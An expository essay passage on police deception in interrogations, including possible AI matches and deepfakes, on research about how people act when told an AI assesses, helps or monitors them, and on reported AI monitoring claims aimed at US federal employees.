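The leading case is *Frazier v. Cupp*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1969. Police had falsely told a murder suspect that his associate had confessed and implicated him. The Court held that the lie was relevant but did not by itself make the confession involuntary. Judges must decide from all the circumstances whether the police overbore the suspect's will. Logan shows that lower courts have accepted confessions after police lied about fingerprints, DNA and surveillance video. In Maine, police even suggested that they had satellite images of the suspect's car at the crime scene.

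Some courts treat fabricating evidence differently from lying to a suspect about it. In *State v. Cayward* (1989), Florida police typed two false laboratory reports, one on a state agency's stationery and one on a private testing company's. Both stated that the suspect's semen was on the victim's underwear. He had repeatedly denied the crime, but confessed after seeing the reports. A Florida appeals court ruled the confession inadmissible and banned such fabrication altogether. The court thought an official-looking document would persuade a suspect more easily than a spoken claim. It also worried that a fake report might stay in police files and later be mistaken for a real one, and that the practice would damage trust in the police.

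A New Jersey appeals court adopted the same rule in 2003, after police played a suspect a tape on which an officer pretended to be an eyewitness to the killing. Kentucky's Supreme Court chose a weaker rule in 2016, presuming that showing a suspect a fake DNA report is unconstitutional but letting prosecutors try to prove that the report did not overwhelm him. But most courts still allow fabricated evidence in interrogations. Nevada's Supreme Court saw no real difference between lying about a report and printing a fake one, and a California court accepted a confession that followed a made-up graph from a fake polygraph test.

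### AI matches and fabricated recordings

Under these rulings, a detective who falsely says that an AI has matched a suspect's face or voice is in much the same legal position as one who lies about fingerprints. If he prints a fake match report with a photograph and a confidence score, the confession might be inadmissible in Florida or New Jersey but admissible in Nevada.

A suspect can accuse a human witness of lying or making a mistake, but he can't easily dispute a score from software he has never seen. Researchers quoted by Logan found that both guilty and innocent suspects have more trouble explaining away evidence that supposedly comes from scientific technology. Because police do use face recognition, a false claim of a match is easy to believe. An invented AI match might therefore be at least as persuasive as an invented fingerprint match, but no experiment seems to have compared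 them.

The detective could also make a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated recording, of the suspect at the scene or of an accomplice blaming him. Experiments with older video-editing methods suggest it would be powerful. In one study, nearly all the participants who saw a doctored video of themselves confessed to something they had not done, and they confessed sooner than people who had only heard that a video existed. In another, 60 students played a computerised gambling game, and some later saw a fake video of a fellow player cheating. Nearly half of those who saw it were willing to testify that they had witnessed the cheating in person, compared with one in ten of those who were only told about it.

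Logan adds that people are bad at recognising deepfakes and overestimate their ability to do so. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin is less worried about false evidence in general, because he thinks suspects, innocent or guilty, can often tell that it is false. An innocent man who sees himself on video in a place he has never visited has an advantage over the volunteers in deepfake studies, who usually have only the images to judge by. But realising that the video is fake may not help him much if he expects a jury to believe it. He may also assume that the police would not fake a video, since many people wrongly think the law forbids police to lie about evidence.

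When Logan's article appeared in April 2025, there were no reported cases of police using deepfakes in interrogations, and none seems to have come to light since. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most American defendants plead guilty, and disclosure rules usually keep them from learning before they plead that police deceived them.

Police have, however, misused AI in other ways, or been suspected of it. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe an English officer who gave Microsoft Copilot a victim's interview transcript and asked for the most "tear‑jerking" statement possible, to get the offender the highest sentence. Prosecutors and police in Derbyshire are investigating another officer over claims of using AI to create evidence in several cases. Thomsen (2026), in *Politibetjent efterforskes*, reported in June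 that this officer was off frontline duty and that nobody had been arrested. The Derbyshire case is thought to be the first of its kind in Britain, according to Beschizza (2026) in *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*. As far as the reports reveal, neither officer showed fake evidence to a suspect.

Logan wants a complete ban on deepfakes in interrogations. The present test, whether police overbore a suspect's will, gives officers little idea in advance of what they may do and judges little guidance afterwards. Brickey (2026), in *Police and AI*, would rather have state legislatures forbid AI-made evidence before police start using it. Either ban would deal with the most convincing fakes. But a ban that covered only fabricated recordings and documents would still let a detective say that an AI had identified the suspect. A spoken claim alone was enough in the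 experiments on keystrokes and hidden cameras.

### Bans for minors, and the English rule

Some American states already restrict spoken lies, but mainly when police question minors, who seem to be at greater risk of confessing falsely. The Journalist's Resource's *False confessions, new data and law enforcement interrogations* cites 2013 figures in which false confessions featured in 38% of exonerations for crimes allegedly committed by people under 18, and in 11% of those for adults.

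Illinois passed the first law restricting police deception of minors during interrogation in 2021, and Oregon soon followed, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Illinois Bans Police Deception in Juvenile Interrogations* (2021). CSG Midwest's *Should deception be allowed in police interrogation of juveniles?* (2024) reports that Indiana had become the ninth state with such a restriction. Other states may have added one since January 2024. A Minnesota bill that would have protected suspects of every age failed to get out of committee in 2023.

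Under Illinois law, courts presume that a confession is inadmissible if police obtained it by knowingly giving a minor false information about evidence or making unauthorised statements about leniency, according to the Innocence Project's *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in Illinois*. Prosecutors can still use the confession if they show that it was probably voluntary, so the law is weaker than a ban. Because the deception must be knowing, the law might not cover an officer who sincerely tells a teenager that a worthless lie detector is always right.

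English courts are stricter, even when the suspect is an adult. In *R v Mason*, police falsely told an arson suspect and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprint on glass from the bottle used to start the fire. He confessed, and in 1987 the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because of the lie. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, if the defence raises the issue, a court must also exclude a confession unless prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that the police did not obtain it by oppression, or by words or actions likely to make it unreliable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that other countries' experience suggests limits on deception do not hamper investigations, though comparisons between countries cannot isolate the effect of one rule.

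A ban on lying would not have protected Deskovic, however, because the police did have DNA to test. He was wrong about the law, not the evidence, because he assumed that a favourable result would cancel his confession. Police who mention a pending test could correct that mistake by telling suspects that they may be convicted on a confession whatever the test shows.

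## When people think an AI is grading, selecting or supervising them

A suspect who hears that an AI has identified him must decide whether to confess, while a job applicant who hears that an AI will assess her usually has nothing to confess but must decide how to present herself. Employers rarely explain what the AI assesses, so she guesses. Some studies of how people respond used a real AI to do the assessing. In others, the researchers only announced one or asked people to imagine it.

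### The AI assessment effect

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants for *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025). They found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI, rather than a person, is assessing them. They call this the AI assessment effect.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. Half read that an AI would assess them, although there was no AI, and half read that a person would. Everyone rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average analytical score was 6.00 in the AI group and 5.59 in the other group (d = 0.44), a difference about as large as the average effect of the bogus pipeline. Intuition scores were lower in the AI group, averaging 4.20 compared with 4.82.

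The effect ranged from 0.22 to 0.72 in four similar studies and was 0.30 in a representative sample of 1,166 Americans. In that sample, it was stronger among younger people but did not measurably depend on how much people knew about AI or how often they used it.

All these people only said what they would do. Goergen and colleagues gave 1,789 people a real incentive, the chance to join a select pool of research participants. Each person ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, after reading that either an algorithm or a person would assess the ranking. The rankings did affect who got in, so some algorithm apparently existed, though a very simple one could have been enough.

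The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 in the most analytical ranking possible and 26 in the least. The median total was 18 with a human assessor and 16 with an algorithm. Moving one analytical attribute above two intuitive ones would produce that difference, so the effect is small.

The evidence from real job applicants is weaker. Researchers advertised an event-planning job on Upwork, a website for freelancers, in two versions. One said an AI would assess applicants, and the other said a person would, though apparently no AI was actually used. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the AI version and 4.02 for the human version. But the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and freelancers chose whether to apply, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

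Another 1,421 people had just completed a game-based assessment for a real employer. The company running it had not told them who or what was assessing them, but on average they suspected an algorithm. Those who suspected one more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, although the correlation was only 0.12. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works, the company's hiring software doesn't use AI. Some applicants may therefore have adapted to an AI that didn't exist, even though nobody had claimed there was one.

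The bogus pipeline generally makes people's answers less flattering, because they expect the machine to detect lies. An AI assessor seems to have the opposite effect, because people expect it to score whatever they tell it. In one study by Goergen and colleagues, people who described themselves without being assessed averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. If people are most honest when nobody is assessing them, expecting an AI distorted their answers more than twice as much as expecting a human did.

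### Changing what people think the AI values

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a common belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to feelings or intuition. People in the college study rated how much each assessor emphasized analytical qualities, giving the AI 5.79 out of 7 and the human 4.19. If this belief causes the effect, changing it should change how people present themselves.

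The researchers tested this by repeating the ranking task with a third group. In one experiment, the third group first wrote down why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at. In another, they read that algorithms can process emotion and intuition, then wrote down a reason why this one might focus on those qualities. In the final experiment, the researchers told the third group that an AI would handle the early stages and a person would make the final decision, which is a common arrangement in hiring. The table shows the median score for each group. Lower scores mean that people presented themselves as more analytical.

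| What the third group did or heard | Human assessor | Algorithm | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered why they might be wrong about the algorithm | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Considered why it might focus on emotion and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Heard that a person would decide after the AI | 20 | 18 | 19 |

The effect disappeared when people questioned their expectations, and reversed slightly when they imagined an AI that could deal with emotion. This is good evidence that people try to meet the criteria they think the AI uses.

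This evidence has weaknesses. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the third group, mostly at the writing exercise, compared with fewer than 30 from each of the other groups. Those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative. In a pretest, the same exercise closed only about half of the gap between people's beliefs about the algorithm and their beliefs about the human, yet in the main experiment it closed the whole gap in behaviour. People may also have guessed from the exercise which answers the researchers hoped for, and the exercise about emotion came close to being an instruction on what to emphasise.

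Still, these results suggest that applicants respond both to an employer's use of AI and to what the employer says about it. A company that falsely claimed to have an emotion-reading AI could probably get applicants to play up their intuition, even if its software only counted keywords.

### Who would get the job

A shift of less than half a point on a seven-point scale could still affect who gets hired. Goergen and colleagues used answers from one of their two-stage studies to simulate an employer that accepts only people with an average analytical score above 6. They found that 27% of participants would be selected if an AI assessed them but not if a person did. Other cut-offs produced similar patterns.

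This figure probably overstates the effect on real hiring. People who experienced both assessors scored an average of 5.52 with a human and 6.00 with an AI, which means many were close enough to the cut-off for a small change to move them across it. People also answer the same questions a little differently from one week to the next, so some would cross the cut-off even if the assessor stayed the same.

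Most employers have a fixed number of jobs, so if every applicant raised her score by half a point, the same people would still be at the top. The announcement changes who gets the job only if some applicants exaggerate more than others, for example because they are younger or keener to please. The simulation is better evidence that employers shouldn't compare applicants who expected an AI to assess them with applicants who expected a person to. That may matter more as laws in places such as Illinois and New York City require employers to disclose AI assessment.

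### A real AI that graded people's work

Most of these studies relied on people's descriptions of themselves. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday life. They told 105 people that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a human graduate would. Both claims were true, and the AI was GPT-4o, then the most advanced ChatGPT model. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned the writer $1.

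People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote more than the other group, averaging 251 characters per caption compared with 229, but spent less time on each one, 85 seconds compared with 94. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4%. The researchers treated pasting as a sign that someone was using an outside tool, possibly another AI. They suggest that people may expect a human grader to disapprove of AI help.

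It is less clear whether the captions were worse. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption out of 9, regardless of which assessor the writer had expected.

| Grader | Writers who expected a human | Writers who expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The students gave grades about 0.10 points higher to the people who expected ChatGPT. But they also favored long captions, giving about one extra point for every 100 characters. The ChatGPT group's captions were 22 characters longer, which should have raised their grades by about 0.22 points. At equal length, their captions would have scored about 0.12 points lower, so Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell.

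That conclusion is fair if quality means how good a caption is for its length. But people wrote longer captions because they expected ChatGPT, and an employer would receive those longer captions. An employer with the same tastes as the students would have slightly preferred the captions from the group that expected the AI.

People assigned a human grader also said a high score would make them happier, rating the feeling at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 among people assigned ChatGPT. This might explain why they took more care, although the researchers asked about it only after the work was finished. The task lasted a little over an hour and the AI judged only finished captions, so the experiment provides little evidence about continuous monitoring of employees.

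Employers might switch to AI assessment because it is cheaper. In the study, grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day's work for one of the researchers. The three students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. At those prices, an employee who is told that an AI grades her work has good reason to believe it.

### Help from an AI that did not exist

Believing that an AI is helping them might also affect how well people perform. Researchers have tested this in placebo experiments, promising people help from an AI that didn't exist.

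*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which people rearranged letters to make words. In the main comparison, 75 people completed two rounds. The researchers said that an AI would use the webcam to read participants' stress and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty in one round but not the other. In fact, the software chose puzzles at random in both.

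Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, attached electrodes to 64 people and asked them to identify letters that flashed on a screen. An AI would supposedly adjust the pace to suit each person's stress and performance. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. They told the students that an AI would smooth out jerky movements in one round and, in another, adapt the mouse to readings from a sensor under the student's other hand. AI washing means overstating to customers or investors how much AI a product uses or what it can do.

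| Study | What people thought, with and without the supposed AI | What they achieved, with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues | Would solve 24.4 and 21.1 of 40 puzzles | Solved 24.5 and 24.3 |
| Kloft and colleagues | Estimated 142 and 130 of 200 letters correct | 90.1% and 89.4% correct |
| von Felten and colleagues (smoothing) | Rated expected performance 5.6 and 3.6 out of 7 | Scored 5.57 and 5.54 on a measure of speed and accuracy |

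In all three experiments, the supposed AI raised people's expectations of how well they would do much more than it changed what they did. The people solving word puzzles predicted their score with the AI almost exactly but wrongly expected to do worse without it. Many of the students using the mouse described the fake AI as smoother or faster, and none suspected deception, even when asked.

Kloft and colleagues found a small improvement. People responded about 7 milliseconds faster with the supposed AI on, and were slightly more accurate. But practice made them 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves of the experiment. It is also doubtful that belief caused the improvement, because it was no smaller among people who later said they hadn't believed in the AI. Only 27 of the 64 said they had fully believed in it, but the researchers asked after revealing the trick, when some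 may not have wanted to admit being fooled.

Kloft and colleagues told about half of their participants that an AI system made people perform worse and feel more stressed. Those participants still expected to do better with it.

These experiments suggest that a claim about an AI can change people's choices more easily than their abilities. An applicant can choose to call herself analytical, for example, but not to have a steadier hand. Exams involve both, because a student decides whether to cheat while feeling nerves she can't control.

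### Exams watched by software

Proctorio is software that supervises students taking exams at home. It records them through their webcam and microphone, tracks what they do on the computer, and uses AI to flag suspicious behaviour for staff to check. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues tested the real system at the University of Twente in the Netherlands during the COVID-19 pandemic. Thirty computer science students sat a mock exam. The researchers asked six to cheat, five to behave nervously but honestly, and the other 19 to take the exam as usual.

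Proctorio flagged none of the six students who cheated. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing anyone's role caught one. The software also flagged none of the 24 honest students, while the staff wrongly suspected one. The researchers then adjusted the settings, knowing who had cheated, and still could not get three of the six into the most suspicious fifth of the class.

A clear majority of the students still believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare Proctorio to a placebo, which helps because people believe it works.

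Six cheats are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. A system that caught 30% of such cheats would still miss all six about 12% of the time. These students also knew a lot about computers and could discuss their plans with one another, though an earlier informal test had suggested that the software missed simpler kinds of cheating too. The evidence for deterrence is weaker still, because it consists of the opinions of students taking an exam that didn't count.

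Those opinions are still plausible. If a student values the benefit of cheating at 100 and the harm of expulsion at 5,000, the compliance formula predicts that she will stay honest as long as p is above 2%. Some of the deterrence may also be justified, since a camera would easily reveal two students openly working together. But if the system detects almost no cheating, students may stop believing in it once they share their experiences.

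Studies suggest that real monitoring lowers scores, possibly because it stops cheating. Much of this monitoring used cameras and human proctors, with little or no AI. Bergmans and colleagues describe two American online courses where average scores dropped by 10% to 20% after the courses adopted a proctoring tool in 2018. They also describe an online course with 147 students, where those without a proctor scored 14% higher and took twice as long. In both cases the groups could have differed in other ways, because the first compared different years and the second compared class sections that depended on students' majors.

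A randomised experiment by Karim and others is more informative. It gave 295 people two tests of cognitive ability, one with answers they could look up online and one without. This can help separate cheating from nerves, because monitoring should lower scores on the first test if it only stops people from looking things up, whereas anxiety could lower scores on both. Bergmans and colleagues report that the people without a proctor scored higher. But 30% of the people assigned to proctoring withdrew, compared with 19% of the others, so the groups who finished were no longer fully comparable. Some of those who left may have planned to cheat, and others may have disliked being on camera.

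Another experiment, by Hylton and others, compared students with and without webcam monitoring. The unmonitored students scored 3% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to *Examining the Examiners* (2021), a study of students' views on proctoring. They also took about 30% longer and thought they had more chances to cheat. Hylton's team suggested that anxiety might explain the monitored students' slightly lower scores. *Examining the Examiners* also describes research by Woldeab and Brothen, who found that among students prone to test anxiety, stress during the exam was more closely linked to poor results when a remote proctor was watching.

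This harms honest students even if the software never flags them. The harm could be just as great with a fake proctor, provided that students believed in it. It may also fade as they get used to monitoring. For two semesters at the University of Minnesota, students who took proctored exams online scored 8% lower than students who took them in person, but the gap disappeared in the third semester. Students chose which kind of exam to take, though, so the gap may have disappeared because different students chose the online version.

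### Warnings that software will detect AI-written text

Universities also warn students that software will check their essays. Older warnings about plagiarism, which concerned real software, had mixed success. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive year groups after their school introduced detection software and penalties. At the University of Botswana, a warning about the plagiarism checker Turnitin was followed by a much smaller drop, from 20.5% to 16.2%. A student who copies a paragraph knows what the software can detect and how to comply, but it is harder to know what makes a text look AI-written.

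Tabach tested a warning about AI detection on 21 people. Each wrote two short opinion pieces about remote work and could use a real AI chatbot for help. Twelve read that an AI detection tool would analyse their text and that the researcher would record the score. The other nine read no warning. Tabach reports no detector scores, so he may have announced the tool without using it. He assigned people to the groups alternately, not at random.

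Most people still used the chatbot after reading the warning. The median overlap between a submission and the chatbot's text was 0.953 with the warning and 0.978 without it, where 1 means an exact copy. People who read the warning spent longer on each piece, a median of 668 seconds compared with 560, and a few wrote without the chatbot's help.

Tabach then showed pairs of texts to 251 judges and asked which one a human had written. In 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Excluding one writer who had never used the chatbot lowers this to 52%. Each text appeared in many comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a handful of writers, and the usual test of statistical significance overstates its certainty.

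The small effect is unsurprising because the warning carried no penalty. In the compliance formula, a penalty of zero gives people no reason to obey, even if they are certain the detector works. A university that can fail or expel students would probably get a much stronger response, but this experiment cannot show how much stronger.

After the caption task, Almog and colleagues asked people whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 of the 208 said yes. The researchers then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-written, and 29 predicted that it would. As in the bogus pipeline, people were more forthcoming when they had to predict a machine's result.

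But their prediction doesn't necessarily mean they used an AI. Thirteen of those 29 people had never pasted any text. Some may have retyped an AI's words or asked it for ideas. Others may have written every caption themselves and expected the detector to get it wrong.

An AI-text detector's accuracy varies with the AI that produced the text, how much a person has edited it, and who the human writers are, so no single figure applies to every classroom. Universities also cannot safely rely on the advertised figure, since the US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against one vendor for exaggerating its detector's accuracy.

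Even a fairly good detector's flags become less reliable if the warning deters students from using AI. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80% of the AI-written essays and 5% of the human-written ones. It flags 160 AI-written essays and 40 human-written ones, so one flag in five is wrong. Suppose a warning then cuts the number of AI-written essays to 50. The same detector flags 40 of them and about 48 human-written ones, so more than half of the students it flags did nothing wrong. A teacher who still expects one flag in five to be wrong will trust the flags too much.

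## Claims of AI monitoring at work

An employer can claim to monitor an employee every working day for years, while an exam lasts only a few hours. This gives the employee more time than a student has to learn what the software misses, but she may lose her job if she tests it and gets caught.

### What the software can do

Just Security, a website about law and national security, describes activity trackers that take screenshots or measure how much a mouse moves. Employees can't always tell whether these features are on. An employer who calls a count of mouse movements a productivity score is claiming more than the tracker measures, even if the count is accurate. For example, an engineer thinking through a fault moves the mouse less than a colleague tidying a spreadsheet.

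The other kind is ordinary office software. Administrators of Microsoft Teams, Slack and similar systems may be able to read direct messages, emails and meeting notes. They don't need AI for that, but a language model could go through everyone's messages, which an administrator doesn't have time to do.

Other vendors sell software that supposedly infers attention or mood from faces and voices, or predicts who will resign or leak information. Published independent tests of these products seem scarce, so an employer may have to rely mostly on the vendor's claims. Inferring boredom from a face has much the same weakness as inferring lies from sweat, since a blank look can also come from concentration or poor sleep.

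Predicting leaks has the same problem as screening for spies, because leakers are rare. Suppose a firm with 5,000 employees uses software to predict who will resign and who will leak, and for each prediction it flags 80% of the people who will and 5% of those who won't. If 750 people resign in a year, about three-quarters of the resignation flags are right, but if five people leak, only about one in 60 of the leak flags is right.

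### Five bullet points for an AI

On 22 February 2025, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, emailed the entire federal workforce. It asked each employee to reply by the end of Monday with about five bullet points on what they had accomplished in the past week. Elon Musk, who was leading a cost-cutting initiative called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had just announced on X that he would treat silence as a resignation. OPM's email did not mention that threat, and neither Musk nor OPM mentioned AI.

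The claim about AI came from three unnamed sources in NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, published on the day of the deadline. They said a large language model (LLM) would read the replies and determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical", and that OPM had banned links and attachments for this reason. Musk denied it, writing "No LLM needed here", according to The Daily Beast.

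The threat of dismissal was just as uncertain. OPM told agencies that replies were voluntary and that silence did not mean resignation. Musk then wrote that, if the President agreed, employees who failed to answer a second time would lose their jobs. The FBI and the Defense Department told staff not to reply, while the Department of Transportation told its staff to reply. The health department first ordered replies, then warned that "malign foreign actors" might read them.

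Scott Kupor, who became OPM's director that July, later described the use of AI on the replies as "very light" and probably limited to summaries, according to FedScoop's *OPM's Scott Kupor*. He also called the processing "very manual" and "not efficient", according to KSL's *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email*. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) describes a specialist who ran scripts to analyse the replies, but such scripts need not involve AI. Kupor arrived after the busiest period and was plainly unsure of the details, so his account doesn't rule out heavier use earlier. But nobody in authority has confirmed that an AI decided whose job was necessary.

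A language model could certainly have summarised five bullet points in 2025. Using them to decide whether the government needs a particular job is much harder, because a fluent writer can make a dispensable job sound vital. Some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency also sent their staff sample replies to make answering easier, so an AI might have been assessing the managers' writing instead of the employees' own.

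OPM ended the programme in August 2025. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled that OPM had illegally shared millions of employees' records with DOGE (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026). The ruling concerned access to personal data and is not evidence that an AI was reading anyone's messages.

### A search for disloyal language

A second claim was more frightening because it covered everything employees wrote or said at work. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cited two people who said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor Teams and other software for language hostile to Trump or Musk. One manager reportedly advised, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

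Reuters could not confirm that any such AI was running. The EPA replied that it was looking at using AI to improve its administration but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not directly say whether AI was monitoring staff.

*Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy* (Berg and Gedeon) reports similar accounts from more than two dozen federal employees. In one email, a manager at an association of state water officials warned colleagues that the EPA was transcribing all its calls and virtual meetings and feeding them to an AI tool. The manager said an AI notetaker had appeared in one meeting's participant list, which is weak evidence because people often add such tools just to take minutes. The EPA denied recording or transcribing anything but did not specifically address the AI tool, and the White House called the whole story false.

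In March 2026, PEER (2026), a group that supports environmental public employees, was still requesting records that might show whether the warnings were true, such as lists of keywords or scores for employees' "ideological neutrality". PEER said the EPA had not explained in detail how it was using AI. The warnings may therefore have been true, exaggerated or a bluff, and the officials who gave them may not have known which.

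Some of the other monitoring was real. A State Department employee showed Berg and Gedeon images of software that had recorded individual keystrokes. At the US Agency for International Development, the acting administrator suddenly appeared in a group chat of more than 40 contractors, according to a former employee who was in the chat. Neither case required AI, but both made the AI claim easier to believe.

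Official denials did little to reassure people. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles government procurement, announced that it had "no plans to surveil employees". As with the call-centre notice, people could not tell from the wording whether the statement was true.

### How federal staff changed their behaviour

Employees had begun to take precautions before OPM's email. On 17 February 2025, CNN (2025) published interviews with more than a dozen of them, one of whom asked, "Does the truth matter, if everyone believes it?" Some turned off their phones at home or bought bags that block radio signals. An employee in Nevada avoided words that a language model might pick out of Teams messages. At the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, managers urged scientists to write meeting notes offline and post a "clean version" without terms such as "climate change".

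State Department staff later told Berg and Gedeon that they ran taps and white noise machines to cover their conversations. Former staff of the development agency said that everyone had moved to private messaging apps. These accounts show how fear of monitoring can silence people, but not how often it did. Reporters spoke to people who were willing to talk, and probably heard more from frightened staff than from those who carried on normally. The government was also dismissing thousands of employees at the time, so some might have kept quiet even without rumours about AI.

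The replies to OPM are more direct evidence. *'Political stunts' and 'efforts to humiliate'* (2026) describes about 200 replies from OPM's own staff, which a lawsuit made public. Most were plain lists of tasks. One person accounted for the day in hourly and half-hourly blocks, including lunch. Another complained about "political stunts" and said the threat of dismissal was moot because they were already retiring.

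An employee could think Musk was almost certainly bluffing and still have reason to reply, so a reply is not good evidence that the employee believed the threat. If writing five bullet points takes ten minutes and losing the job would cost a year's pay, replying is worthwhile as long as silence adds more than about a 1 in 12,500 chance of dismissal. E&E News' *RIP Musk's '5 things' emails* reports that some employees feared their answers could get them fired, so belief in the threat probably influenced what they wrote more than whether they replied.

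The nonprofit that sued for the replies estimated that about 2.9 million emails were still outstanding across the government. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about 23 years of full-time work. The report that an AI would read them was plausible partly because it would be hard for people to read so many.

### A person or an algorithm

Psychologists compared AI and human surveillance in experiments published in 2024. In some, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored their work. After several minutes, the monitor told them they weren't producing enough ideas and should try harder. In one experiment, more than 30% of the people monitored by the supposed AI later criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those monitored by the research assistant. People who thought an AI was watching also came up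 with fewer ideas.

Both groups got the same complaint, so the difference must have come from what they believed about the monitor. The researchers attribute it to a loss of autonomy, which people try to restore by resisting. In another experiment, people imagined working in a call centre where either humans or an AI would analyse some of their calls. Compared with human analysis, AI analysis left them feeling less autonomous and more inclined to quit when its purpose was to evaluate them, but not when it was only to help them improve.

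Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argue nearly the opposite, that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that no human is watching. The two findings may be compatible. An algorithm that gives private feedback spares people the embarrassment of being watched by a human, but one that reports to the boss doesn't, and may also be harder to argue with. Federal employees had no reason to find an AI comforting, because they expected it to pass their words to Musk's team.

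For *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) used a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online and already work under algorithms. They argue that whether these workers comply, change what they do or resist depends partly on "decontextualization", the way surveillance separates an action from its circumstances. For example, a tracker might record ten idle minutes but not that the website had crashed. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to a kind of monitoring.

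Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to vary only what employees hear about continuous monitoring. A good one would tell a random half of a workforce that an AI reviews their messages, and turn the AI on for a separately chosen random half. This would separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of what managers do with the results.

### Gaming the measure, and leaving

Some employees respond by focusing on whatever they think the system counts. People who wrote captions for an AI grader may have done this when they wrote longer captions but spent less time on them. The federal employee who listed every half hour in an email may have been doing the same, although a single email can't show what work went undone.

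Faking activity takes even less effort. A cheap device that moves the mouse will defeat a tracker that counts mouse movements, and an employer who believes the activity score may even reward the person using it. Surveys and dismissals don't reliably show how many people use these devices, because successful fakers stay hidden.

There is better evidence for resistance, at least in the laboratory, where researchers counted criticisms. A 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples of employees and experimental participants also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour under electronic monitoring, with a correlation of 0.09 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Part of this correlation could arise because employers have more reason to monitor people who misbehave.

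The evidence on quitting is weaker, because saying you would leave an imagined call centre job is much easier than giving up a salary. About 75,000 federal employees accepted a resignation offer that OPM sent in January 2025, but their departures provide very little evidence about AI monitoring, because the offer included pay and came weeks before the reports about the bullet points.

### Does the threat pay?

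Employers have a reasonable case for monitoring. One dishonest employee can steal a customer database, and no firm can have someone watch every employee in person. By the compliance formula, even a small p should deter her if dismissal and prosecution would hurt her far more than the data would benefit her, and a notice about AI might provide that deterrent at almost no cost to the firm.

The evidence gives little reason to expect monitoring to make people work better. The 2022 meta-analysis found a correlation of −0.01 between electronic monitoring and performance, which is practically zero. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10). These are averages over many systems, most of them without modern AI, and some kinds of monitoring may work much better than others.

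However, average performance is a poor test of the argument about theft, because very few employees steal. Suppose 1,000 people each produce work worth $100,000 a year, and a notice prevents one theft a year that would have cost $250,000. The notice pays for itself only if it lowers everyone's output by less than 0.25%. No meta-analysis of this kind could detect a drop that small. The employer's case therefore depends on the notice's effect on the honest majority, which employers seldom measure.

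The effect of such a claim probably depends a lot on its wording. A notice that software logs every large download would worry few people other than data thieves, but a rumour that an AI searches all messages for bad attitudes affects everyone who writes them, including scientists who have to mention the climate in their work.

Monitoring can also create the security risk it is meant to reduce. OPM's inspector general warned that employees might have put sensitive or classified details in their replies to justify their jobs. OPM had no procedures for finding such details and did not know whether everyone with access to the replies had the right clearance. At ten minutes each, the 2.9 million outstanding emails would have taken about 480,000 hours to write. By July 2025, Kupor was openly asking whether the government was getting any value from the emails.

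### Recording children's emergency care

Hospitals have a stronger reason to watch their staff, because a mistake can kill a patient. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that record the treatment of children in emergencies. These systems are real, and some can already recognise what a trauma team is doing or transcribe what its members say. The paper's argument is based on existing research, not a new experiment.

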